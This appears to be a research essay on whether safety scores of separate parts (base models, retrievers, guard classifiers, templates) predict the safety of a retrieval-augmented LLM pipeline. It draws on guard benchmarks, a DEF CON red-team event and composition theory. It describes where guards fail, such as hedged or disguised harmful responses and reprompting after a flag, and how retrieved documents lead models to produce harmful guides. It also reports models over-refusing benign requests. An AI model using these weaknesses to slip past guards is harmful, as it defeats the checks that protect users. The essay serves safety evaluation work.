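# Whether the Safety Scores of Components Predict the Safety of a Language-Model Pipeline

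## The parts of a pipeline and how each is scored

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Companies usually combine it with a retriever, which searches a collection of documents, and with guard classifiers, which are separate models or rule sets that label a query or response safe or unsafe and can block it. A prompt template, which is a piece of fixed text, joins the instructions, documents and query into the model's input. The whole application, with its parts in a fixed order, is called a pipeline. Answering queries with documents fetched from the collection and placed in the model's input is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

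Different teams often make these parts and test them separately. One developer publishes how often a base model gives harmful answers, and another publishes how much harmful text a guard classifier catches. These are component scores, which measure the safety of one part outside the pipeline it will run in. The company that assembles the parts needs a system score, which measures the safety of what the finished pipeline delivers to its users. If component scores predicted system scores, the company could do much less testing.

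### Two queries through a help desk

In an invented example, an assistant helps a company's staff with questions about computers and accounts. One employee types "How do I get back into my account after changing phones?" Another types "How can I read my manager's email without her noticing?"

Each query, q, goes first to the input guard, g_in, which labels it safe or unsafe. Suppose both pass, the second because it resembles an ordinary mailbox question. The retriever, R, then searches the IT manual and returns documents, D. For the first query it finds a page on re-registering a phone, and for the second a page on giving an assistant access to a mailbox, which is harmless in itself. The template, T, puts the help desk's instructions, the documents and the query into a single input. From that input the base model, M, generates a response, y. The output guard, g_out, labels the query and response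 together. If either guard returns "unsafe", the user gets a fixed refusal. In symbols, with r for what the user receives:

D = R(q)
y = M(T(q, D))
r = y if g_in(q) and g_out(q, y) are both "safe"; otherwise r = the fixed refusal

Models usually sample their words, so the response y can differ between runs, and guards output probabilities. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) gives the probabilistic version for a model with an output guard. The user receives y with the probability that the guard assigns to "safe", and otherwise receives the refusal. Summing over all the responses the model might generate gives the distribution of what the system delivers.

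M always receives T(q, D), never q alone. The output guard receives the text that M generates from T(q, D). Only the input guard and the retriever work on the bare query, and even those queries come from the company's staff rather than a test set.

### What each part's score measures

The base model is usually scored by its unsafe response rate, the share of test queries that receive a response judged to violate the safety policy. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure from MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks. Testers send single prompts in 12 hazard categories, with no earlier conversation, and an ensemble of evaluator models marks each response as violating or not. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* converts the percentage of violations into one of five grades. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as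 many violations as a reference system built from two of the safest small open models. The site lists "bare models", which have no external filters, separately from "AI systems", which may include them. If a model appears in both lists, MLCommons tells readers to consider the grade for the configuration they use. In a bare-model test, the question about the manager's email would reach M without the manual page or the help desk's instructions.

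An unsafe response rate also depends on the judge. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had three guard classifiers label the same responses from five open models. Overall, the three flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of responses. They differed more on questions about fraud and scams, where Google's ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 16.2%. Agreement between pairs of classifiers, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. The broad trends were the same with all three judges. Still, a company that compares its own system score with a published component score should use the same judge for both, because otherwise part of the difference will come from the judges.

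Retrievers rarely get a safety score. Engineers commonly measure precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant passages returned, as Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAG-TESTER*. Neither measures harm. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) built a safety measure in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*. They had a language model write a matching passage for each of 520 harmful queries, then mixed those passages with text from Wikipedia. The score is the share of queries for which the retriever ranks the matching passage first, or among the first five. Across six retrievers, the first-place share ranged from 16% to 61%, and the top-five share from 34% to 82%.

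A "safe" score can mean only that the retriever is weak, because the retrievers that found more harmful passages also tended to find more answers to trivia questions. The score also depends on the corpus. The researchers planted a harmful passage for every query, but an IT manual may contain none. A harmless page on mailbox access would not count against the retriever, even if it helped the model produce a harmful answer.

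A guard classifier's score needs to include two error rates. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of a flag given benign content, and the miss rate as the probability of no flag given harmful content. Hu measured both on about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, from seven existing benchmarks. Among general-purpose models prompted to act as guards, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. Purpose-built guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

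*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports much better results. It tested 33 guards, and the best on harmful queries, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.0%. Both the guards and the tests differ from Hu's. *BELLS-O* left out borderline content, while one of Hu's seven sources consists of prompts chosen to provoke exaggerated caution. *CorrectGuard* (2026) notes that guard performance can vary substantially with the evaluation data and the application, which limits how far benchmark results transfer to production.

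Scoring an output guard also requires someone to supply harmful responses. Waibl and colleagues used an uncensored model to write them and a second model to paraphrase them, and the paraphrasing removed hedges that the first model had left in. The help desk's g_out will instead label the responses that a safety-trained model produces when its training fails, and these may well be more hedged and harder to classify.

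The template usually has no score of its own, and it is hard to see what one would measure, since a template does nothing until a model receives it. But it can still affect safety. Indira Saravanan and Fraser list safety instructions in the system prompt among the safeguards of a production pipeline, along with filters and curation of the corpus. Even an instruction written for accuracy can change a safety result. Maiztegui and colleagues used a template that instructed the model to say when it lacked the information to answer. At the help desk, such an instruction might prevent an improvised answer about the manager's email, but also a useful answer about the new phone.

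### Two scores for the whole

Both system scores are based on r, the text that reaches the user. The unsafe response rate, U, is the share of harmful test queries for which r violates the policy. The false refusal rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or declines.

Alfarra and colleagues show how much a component's score can differ from the system's. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, a small Llama 3 model gave safe responses 71% of the time alone and 99% of the time with an output guard. The 99% may be too high, because the judge was a larger version of the guard and may miss the same unsafe responses. It also doesn't measure F, since a pipeline that refused every query would score 100%.

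In *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of guards for text and other media, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had a respectable safety score of 80.3 but the worst utility score, 34.5, because it labelled so many benign queries harmful.

How to trade the two errors depends on who uses the system. Hu gives a cost formula for guards that works equally well for a pipeline:

cost = (1 − π) × F + π × λ × U

Here π is the share of queries that are harmful, and λ is the number of false refusals that one unsafe response counts as. Suppose two of the general-purpose models serve as guards, with their false-alarm rates as F and their miss rates as U. OLMo-2-7B has rates of 10% and 54%, and Gemma-2-9B has rates of 27% and 7.5%. If 5% of queries are harmful and both errors count equally (λ = 1), OLMo has the lower weighted error, at 0.12 against 0.26. If an unsafe response counts ten times as much as a false refusal (λ =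 10), Gemma has the lower weighted error, at 0.30 against 0.36. At a help desk the harmful share is probably far below 5%, so F matters more than U unless λ is very large.

To score r, the tester must also decide how to count non-answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separate refusals out of unwillingness from refusals for lack of information, which became more common when they gave the models irrelevant documents. If the help desk replies to the question about the manager's email that its documents do not cover the subject, the tester will record a safe response, but it may stay safe only until somebody adds a page to the manual. The same reply to the employee with the new phone is a retrieval failure, and it counts towards F because the system declined a harmless request. It is therefore useful to log the two kinds of refusal separately. Many responses in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study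 were neither refusals nor harmful, such as a warning followed by advice on protecting a network, so U cannot be found by subtracting the refusals from the total.

### The OLMo and WildGuard exercise

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2024. Attendees looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which ran with WildGuard as its filter. They could not see how the parts fit together. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. A flaw meant behaviour outside the model's documented intent and scope. Participants had to show a systematic departure from the documentation, and a single bad response was generally not enough.

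Most reports concerned the promise that WildGuard would filter harmful content. While processing them, the reviewing panel found that the connection between WildGuard and OLMo was more permissive than the panel had expected. When WildGuard flagged something, the pipeline prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than inserting a guaranteed refusal, so OLMo could still fail to refuse. Participants had no access to this detail.

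It is hard to attribute such a failure to one component. WildGuard had flagged the case correctly, and OLMo's developers had published a guard so that OLMo would not have to handle every refusal alone. The weakness lay in a setting that belonged to neither model. Someone trying to reproduce the report with the same OLMo and WildGuard, but with a fixed refusal whenever WildGuard raised a flag, might find nothing wrong. McGregor and colleagues conclude that documentation has to report the performance of the whole system. A flaw report therefore has to name the specific choice made for every component and setting, including what happens after a guard raises a flag. McGregor and colleagues ran the review themselves and describe what happened in it, without a controlled comparison of the two settings, so their account shows that the setting mattered but not how much.

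### Four meanings of "predict"

People who say that component scores predict system safety can have quite different claims in mind.

A model with a 3% unsafe response rate on bare prompts does not necessarily yield a pipeline with a 3% rate, so the most ambitious reading of the score fails as a general rule. Attaching a guard lowered the rate from 29% to 1%, and documents can raise it. Ghosh and colleagues want their own benchmark's results read strictly as system-level measurements.

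A more modest claim is that some formula combines the components' scores. The simplest formula multiplies the model's unsafe response rate by the output guard's miss rate. For the small Llama 3 model, 29% times a miss rate of about 3% gives the observed 1%. But a prediction made beforehand could have used the 34.5% miss rate that Hu reports for Llama Guard 3, which would have given 10%. The comparison is rough because Alfarra and colleagues used a smaller version of that guard and different test material. Still, it illustrates the problem that the formula requires the guard's miss rate on this model's harmful responses, while the published rate was measured on other text.

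A company choosing between two base models only needs the one that scores safer on its own to also be safer in the pipeline. The evidence on this from Indira Saravanan and Fraser is mixed. Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.1-8B were the two safest of their five models both with and without documents, so a company relying on the scores without documents would have chosen the right model. But Qwen-2.5-7B came third without documents and last when the documents were on the topic of the query or contained the answer. These results come from small models and a single run. *RAIL Guard* (2026), which compares safety in text with safety in tool calls (actions a model takes through other software), also reports a reversal. GPT-5.3 had a lower unsafe rate than GPT-5.2 on text (9.4% against 17.0%) but a higher one on tool calls (16.8% against 8.0%).

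Finally, the component scores might at least bound the result. If a guard can only replace a response with a fixed refusal, adding it cannot increase the number of unsafe responses, and no harmful case that it flags can end in an unsafe response. U is then at most the guard's miss rate on the same cases. If that rate is 10%, the company can promise that no more than 10% of those harmful cases will get an unsafe response, without knowing anything about the base model. Reprompting, as in the OLMo exercise, removes this guarantee. If the model gives a harmful answer on the second attempt to a fifth of the 90% that were flagged, that adds 18 percentage points, and U can reach 28% although the guard's score has not changed.

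## What must hold for component scores to determine the whole

To calculate U, and not just an upper limit on it, a company needs to know how each component behaves on the inputs that reach it.

### The exact rate

Consider one harmful query, q, and the documents, D, that the retriever returns for it. The user receives an unsafe response only if the input guard passes the query, the model then writes something unsafe, and the output guard passes what the model wrote. The chances are:

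a(q) = the chance that g_in passes q
m(q, D) = the chance that M's response to T(q, D) is unsafe
b(q, D) = the chance that g_out passes the response, if the response is unsafe

Their product is the chance of an unsafe delivery for this query and these documents. Averaging over the harmful queries, and over the documents retrieved for each, gives

U = average of a(q) × m(q, D) × b(q, D)

The formula allows the failures to be related, because b is the chance that an unsafe response passes. The model may answer the same input in several unsafe ways, and b weights each by how often the model writes it. If the pipeline reprompts the model after a flag, as the OLMo and WildGuard pipeline did, U has another term for unsafe second attempts.

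Multiplying published component scores replaces each probability in the formula with an average over inputs other than the pipeline's: a benchmark's queries, bare prompts and another model's responses. The product can therefore be wrong even if all three scores are accurate.

U always equals the product of three averages: the share of harmful queries that g_in passes, the share of those that get an unsafe response from M, and the share of those responses that g_out passes. The last two shares cover only the cases that the previous part let through, so a tester has to run the whole pipeline to collect those cases and could then just count the unsafe deliveries. The breakdown is still useful for finding which part to fix.

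### How the product of scores goes wrong

Multiplying published scores is valid if the testers tried each part on the kind of input it will receive, if the parts' failures are independent (or the testers know how they depend on each other), and if no part changes another's input in an untested way. Each invented case below breaks one of these conditions. All start from a help desk with no input guard, a model that responds unsafely to 20% of harmful queries, and an output guard that misses 10% of unsafe responses, so the predicted U is 2%.

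Suppose the 20% comes from bare prompts. In the pipeline, half of the harmful queries retrieve a manual page on the same topic, and with such a page the model responds unsafely 40% of the time. Its overall rate is then 30%, and U is 3%. If the guard's 10% also came from blunter responses than this model writes, and the guard misses 30% of this model's unsafe responses, U is 9%. Component scores can also overstate U, for example if the documents make the model more cautious.

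Independence is harder to meet than it looks, because failures that are independent on each query can still be correlated across queries. Suppose half of the harmful queries are plain and half are disguised as routine requests. The model responds unsafely to 2% of the plain queries and 38% of the disguised ones, an average of 20%. The guard misses 1% of unsafe responses to plain queries and 19% of those to disguised ones, an average of 10%. Even if the two failures are independent on each query, U is half of 2% × 1% plus half of 38% × 19%, or 3.6%. This is higher than the 2% given by multiplying the averages, because the queries that are hard for the model are also hard for the guard. If the guard's two rates were swapped, U would be only 0.4%. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two rates rise and fall together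 from query to query.

A tester can get the right answer here by scoring the guard on this model's own unsafe responses. About 95% of those responses answer disguised queries, so the guard's measured miss rate is 18.1%, and 20% of that is 3.6%.

Even for a fixed query, the misses of two output guards may not be independent. Suppose that for one query the model writes a blunt unsafe answer half the time and a hedged unsafe answer half the time, and that both guards catch every blunt answer and miss every hedged one. Each guard has a miss rate of 50%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 25% of the answers, but they actually both miss 50%. The tester has to compare the guards on the same response text, since that is the input they share. Two guards that miss 10% and 20% of the same set of cases could both miss anywhere from none to 10% of them, so how often real safeguards fail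 together has to be measured.

Separate rates are more informative about false refusals, because a harmless request gets an answer only if every part lets it through. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent with the same structure, which is safe only if all three of its layers of checks hold. The paper's simplest lower bound on the probability that all three hold is the sum of their success rates minus 2. If the input guard blocks 2% of harmless requests, the model declines 3% and the output guard blocks 2%, then at least 98% + 97% + 98% − 200% = 93% of requests get an answer. F therefore lies between 3%, the largest single rate, and 7%, however the parts' refusals overlap.

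Association between failures also moves the two system scores in opposite directions. If the parts tend to refuse the same harmless requests, F is lower than independence predicts. If guards tend to miss the same harmful responses, U is higher than independence predicts. Bensalem and colleagues observe that assuming independence makes their estimates pessimistic when one language model underlies several layers. That is correct for layers that must all hold, but for a stack of guards, where only one needs to catch a harmful response, the same assumption makes the estimate of U optimistic.

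They also give a tighter bound, which adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but it is not always valid. If all three layers fail on the same 10% of runs and work on the rest, the formula gives a safety of at least 100%, when it is actually 90%.

The remaining condition usually fails after testing has finished. Suppose someone adds a sentence to the template telling the model to open with a caution whenever a request could be misused. The model's unsafe response rate falls from 20% to 15%. But the guard was never tested on responses with cautions, and it tends to label them safe, so its miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. U rises from 2% to 6%. The team that tests the model sees an improvement, and the team that tests the guard has no reason to repeat its tests because it has changed nothing. Bensalem and colleagues similarly conclude that, for their layers, developers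 have to estimate all the success rates again from fresh runs after a change of model.

### Promises instead of averages

Engineers who assemble systems from separately checked parts often rely on guarantees about each part rather than averages. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) describes a component's expected behaviour with contracts, each pairing an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component. The method of combining these contracts is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

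In *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ to mean that whenever component M is part of a system satisfying A, the system also satisfies G. If one component guarantees A in any system, and another guarantees G whenever A holds, then the two together guarantee G, and this can be shown without analysing the combined system.

In their worked example, a controller should warn a device before shutting it down, but omits the warning with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly if warned, and 90% of the time if not. The guarantee for the controller is that it sends the warning with probability at least 0.8. The guarantee for the device is that, if it is warned at least that often, it powers down correctly at least 98% of the time, because the probability of failure is at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Together, these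 imply that the whole system meets the 98% requirement.

This works because the 90% applies on every occasion without a warning. Suppose the 90% were instead an average over test shutdowns, in which the device failed whenever its battery was low and never otherwise. If the controller omits its warnings exactly when the battery is low, every unwarned shutdown fails, and the system works only 80% of the time.

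A benchmark score is an average of this second sort. A guard with a 5% miss rate across 20 equally common types of hazard might miss 5% of each type, or all of one type and none of the others. In the second case, if the help desk's harmful queries all belong to the type the guard misses, its miss rate there is 100%. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) mentions a related limit. Some general results on composition cover only properties that can be checked on a single run of a system, which excludes averages over all possible runs.

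A company could state the score as a contract: if the responses reaching the guard have the same distribution as the benchmark's, the guard will miss 5% of the unsafe ones on average. But some earlier part of the pipeline would have to guarantee that distribution, and nobody can promise what a model's unsafe responses will look like after a template change or what employees will ask next month.

Contracts are much easier to write for the ordinary code around the model. A programmer can confirm by reading the code that a flag always produces the fixed refusal, whatever the query. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives sufficient conditions of this kind for pipelines of language-model agents (models that act through other software). For instance, an earlier component must establish whatever a later one requires, a component can gain authority only through a separately authenticated grant, and the system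 must carry out the same action it permitted. These conditions concern only authority and records, so a help desk could meet all of them and still give an employee harmful advice.

Writing down assumptions also makes failures easier to diagnose. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which monitors an agent's tool calls and distinguishes failed assumptions from broken guarantees. In the flagged cases at DEF CON, for instance, WildGuard's guarantee held, but an assumption about the rest of the pipeline failed.

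### Secure systems that leak when joined

Even a proof about each part may not carry over to the whole. The classic case comes from computer security. Noninterference requires that removing all secret inputs from a system leaves its public outputs unchanged, and it applies to systems whose inputs fully determine their outputs. Deducibility security generalises it to other systems by requiring that whatever a public observer sees be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

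*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines whether security properties still hold when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which McCullough co-wrote, gives a counterexample with two systems.

System A receives secret inputs and can also send secret outputs at any time. At some point it sends the public message "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on whether the number of secret events before "stop" was odd or even. An observer who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A may have sent a secret output that changed the count. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it. Each system is deducibility secure.

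When the two systems are connected so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B, both count every secret message that passes between them. If no secret input arrives from outside, their counts agree, and they announce either both "odd" or both "even". An observer who sees one "odd" and one "even" therefore knows that a secret input came from outside. The joined system leaks this information even though both parts meet their specifications.

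Brackin and colleagues' solution is a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change how the system responds to later public inputs, even one that follows immediately. System B is not restrictive, because a secret input followed by "stop" can lead to a different announcement from "stop" alone. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system.

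Whether a security property survives composition also depends on how the components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, meaning that no system's outputs return to it, even indirectly. McLean found that a wider family of security properties generally survives one-way connections but often does not survive feedback. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) shows that, under certain conditions, a whole system can have some security properties that no one has proved for its parts.

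None of these theorems is about unsafe response rates, so the help desk cannot conclude from them that a one-way pipeline is safe. But they make it reasonable to test reprompting after a flag as a separate design, because reprompting sends a guard's output back to the model.

### Spera's three-node counterexample

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a simpler failure for AI agents with different capabilities. Its model consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule names capabilities that together make another one available. An agent is safe if the capabilities it starts with can never lead to a forbidden one.

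To check this, one computes the closure of the agent's starting set, A, which is everything the agent can eventually reach:

C₀ = A
Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose requirements are all in Cᵢ

The calculation stops when a step adds nothing new. The agent is safe if the final set contains no forbidden capability.

The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f. At a help desk, u₁ might be finding the identifier of a manager's mailbox, u₂ granting access to any mailbox given its identifier, and f reading that manager's email.

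An agent with only u₁ starts from {u₁}. The rule also requires u₂, so it adds nothing, and the closure is {u₁}. Likewise, an agent with only u₂ has the closure {u₂}. Both agents are safe on their own. If they work together, they start from {u₁, u₂}, and the rule adds the forbidden capability f, giving {u₁, u₂, f}.

The failure can occur only if some rule requires more than one capability. If every rule required only one, anything the pair could reach would already be reachable by one component alone. Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found joint requirements in 42.6% of them. Such requirements are therefore common, but the figure counts ordinary dependencies between tools, not routes to anything forbidden.

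The theorem concerns what a system can reach. It contains no failure rates, so a company cannot use it to estimate how often, if ever, the combination will cause harm. Spera grants that the mathematics is not new. Logicians and computer scientists have long known that safe sets can combine into unsafe ones, and security researchers have studied the same effect for decades as privilege escalation. Spera claims that the precise formulation for AI agents and the methods for auditing them are new. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the methods.

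Spera concludes that checking components separately gives no formal guarantee for the system, however carefully each one was designed. This is true of verdicts without assumptions. But an assume-guarantee contract for the first agent would be that it cannot reach f provided that no partner supplies u₂, and joining the two agents visibly breaks that assumption. The closure calculation is itself a fast check on the combined system, with a running time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Its weakness is that the list may be incomplete. If nobody has written down that u₁ and u₂ together give f, the calculation will wrongly classify the pair as safe.

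For a language model, writing the list is the difficult part. The manual page on mailbox access may supply exactly the details that the model lacks, but nobody can list in advance every pair of document and query in which the document fills such a gap.

### Does safety exist only for the whole system?

Many safety engineers would expect all of these results. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply research on industrial accidents to AI and treat safety as an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts interact and is hard to describe part by part. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. On this view, a model's safety benchmark results are component-level properties, which are necessary for responsible design but not sufficient to establish safety. The system includes not only the software but also its operators, procedures,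 incentives and the organisation that runs it.

They particularly criticize risk estimates that multiply small failure probabilities for individual components, often taken from the manufacturers. In their view, such estimates give a false sense of control and leave out maintenance and the interactions between risks.

One of their cases closely resembles reusing a component score. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. The subsystem had important differences in the MAX-8, and nobody told the pilots about them. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for over a year. Even if the tanker record was accurate, it described the subsystem in a different aircraft.

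Histories of disasters are good evidence that component records can mislead, but poor evidence of how often they do, because nobody holds an inquiry when a part moves to a new system and works as expected. Kroll and colleagues' argument therefore supports testing the whole system, but not the stronger conclusion that component scores are uninformative.

Proponents of contract-based design reply that some properties do compose, if engineers choose them well and state what they depend on. Restrictiveness is a good precedent. The first definition of security did not hold under composition, so researchers found a stricter one that did. Bensalem and colleagues propose something similar for agents, with a separately certified layer for each kind of safety and a guarantee from each layer that meets the next one's assumption. Their position paper uses illustrative numbers, so it does not show that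 developers could estimate the probabilities well enough in practice.

Whether component scores determine the safety of the whole depends largely on whether people can state the assumptions in advance. Kroll and colleagues warn that a real system may behave in ways its designers' assumptions don't cover. A contract's value also depends on the property it guarantees, and what counts as unsafe depends on the context. Instructions for opening a manager's mailbox are appropriate for an authorised assistant but harmful for an employee who wants to read it unnoticed. A guard that receives only the query and the response may be unable to distinguish the two people.

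To reduce this problem, Bensalem and colleagues propose contracts that tolerate small departures from their assumptions, so that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the departure instead of failing entirely. This requires measuring how far an input departs from the assumptions, and they acknowledge that no suitable measure yet exists for the meaning of text. Some departures are clear without one. If the base model's score relies on the assumption that prompts are bare, the help desk violates that assumption as soon as it retrieves a document.

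## How retrieved documents change the base model's safety

Several research teams have measured how often models respond unsafely to the same questions with and without retrieved documents. For many models, the two rates differ greatly.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models in common use in 2024. The questions came from nine existing datasets and covered 16 categories of risk, including malware, fraud and unauthorised legal advice. Each model answered first without documents and then with five paragraphs from English Wikipedia. BM25, a standard retriever that ranks text by the words it shares with the query, selected the paragraphs from about 20 million. The template's instructions were to use only the model's own knowledge in the first case and only the documents in the second.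 The pipeline had no guard classifier, so the results describe only the retriever, template and base model. Llama Guard 2 judged the responses. In a separate check, it agreed with HarmBench's own judge 85% of the time.

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B's unsafe response rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of categories in which it gave unsafe responses rose from 7 of 16 to all 16. Larger models such as Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o also got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 1%, and Zephyr, which has little safety training left, was very unsafe with or without documents. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

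One question was a request for a guide to evading the police in a car chase. Without documents, Llama-3-8B refused. BM25 then returned paragraphs on the history of car chases, a fugitive bank robber, American case law and Spitfire pilots in the Second World War, the last because it shared words with the question. None answered the question, but with these paragraphs in its input the model wrote the guide. Most of the advice came from its own knowledge, but the model based one suggestion for the driver on a passage about how police track cars.

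### A forecast from separate scores

An and colleagues also scored the documents, which makes it possible to check what a company would have predicted from separate tests. Two models, Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B, looked for harmful answers in each paragraph, and a set of five counted as unsafe if both flagged the same paragraph. By this measure 94.7% of the sets were safe. Llama-3-8B responded unsafely to 7.9% of questions with safe sets and to 31.5% of those with unsafe sets, which together give the overall rate:

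94.7% × 7.9% + 5.3% × 31.5% = 9.2%

A company that had tested the model and the corpus separately might assume that harmless documents leave the model as safe as before. It would then use the bare-prompt rate of 0.3% for the safe sets:

94.7% × 0.3% + 5.3% × 31.5% = 2.0%

This forecast is less than a quarter of the true rate, even though it includes the 31.5% figure, which the company could learn only by testing the model with unsafe documents.

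The gap of 7.2 percentage points, which equals 94.7% × (7.9% − 0.3%), measures how much more often the model responds unsafely when its input contains documents with nothing harmful in them. The model and nearly all of the documents looked safe on their own, so this is an interaction effect, a change in safety that comes from combining two choices and is not explained by their separate effects.

Question difficulty does not explain the gap. Without documents, the model responded unsafely to only 0.3% of all questions, so its rate on the 94.7% that retrieved safe documents cannot have been above 0.32%. Mistakes by the document judges are a more serious possibility. But for mislabelled documents to explain the whole rise, about 29% of the sets would have to be unsafe rather than 5.3% (assuming the same 31.5% rate of unsafe responses on all of them), so the judges would have missed four in five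 unsafe sets. An and colleagues checked a sample by hand and considered the labels reliable. The template is harder to rule out because its instruction changed along with the documents. The 7.2 points therefore reflect the combined effect of the documents and the instruction.

The same calculation works for the other ten models. The table gives unsafe response rates in per cent. An and colleagues measured the first three columns of figures, and the last two are calculated as above.

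| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | Forecast | Actual rate with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
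| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 5.4 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 11.4 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 23.3 | 37.1 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 40.5 | 38.8 |

The forecast is too low for nine models and too high for Gemma-7B and Zephyr. A company couldn't correct it with a standard allowance for retrieval, because the effect varies too much between models. An and colleagues suggest that retrieval may make models less safe in proportion to their inherent safety, but their figures don't support a fixed ratio. Retrieval multiplied Llama-3-8B's rate by about 30 and Mistral-V0.3's by less than two. A fixed addition wouldn't work either, since Claude's rate rose by less than one point and Mistral-V0.3's by almost 17.

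Scores from deliberate attacks on a bare model also fail to predict the pipeline's safety. An and colleagues used automated methods to find prompts that made the bare Llama-3-8B comply with harmful requests, but most of these prompts stopped working once the pipeline added documents. A high attack success rate on a bare model can therefore overstate the danger from those prompts in a pipeline, even while plain questions become more dangerous.

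Cleaning the corpus can help only a little if most unsafe responses come from safe documents. For Llama-3-8B, sets of safe documents accounted for 82% of the unsafe responses. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tried such cleaning on a search agent, a model that decides when to search and what to search for. They had built the agent by training Qwen-2.5-7B solely to answer questions accurately. Removing unsafe documents from its search results lowered its harmful response rate from 32.4% to 31.7% on one set of questions and from 36.3% to 35.2% on another.

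### Which documents make a model less safe

In An and colleagues' study, "safe" documents included close matches, the Spitfire paragraph and everything in between. In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated these cases in RAG-Safety-Bench. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random documents on harmless subjects such as birds and botanical gardens. The researchers supplied the documents themselves, so a retriever's mistakes could not affect the results.

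A response counted as correct if it contained the specific information the question asked for, and as harmful if at least two of three guard classifiers flagged it. The two measures often differ. For example, classifiers may not flag an accurate account of a historical crime or a set of instructions introduced as educational. When the answer was in the documents, Ministral answered correctly most often, but Qwen had the highest rate of harmful responses.

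The figures in this table are percentages of correct answers. The last column describes judged harm, comparing on-topic documents with no documents.

| Model | Harmless questions, answer present | Harmful questions, no documents | Harmful, answer present | Harmful, on-topic | Harmful, random | Change in judged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 | about the same or lower |
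| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 | about the same or lower |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 | about the same or lower |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 | slightly higher |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 | higher |

All five models gave harmful responses most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random. The low rate with random documents is evidence against a popular explanation, that any long input weakens a model's safety training. The effect of on-topic documents without the answer varied by model, and they clearly raised harm only for Qwen. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied the harmful details anyway.

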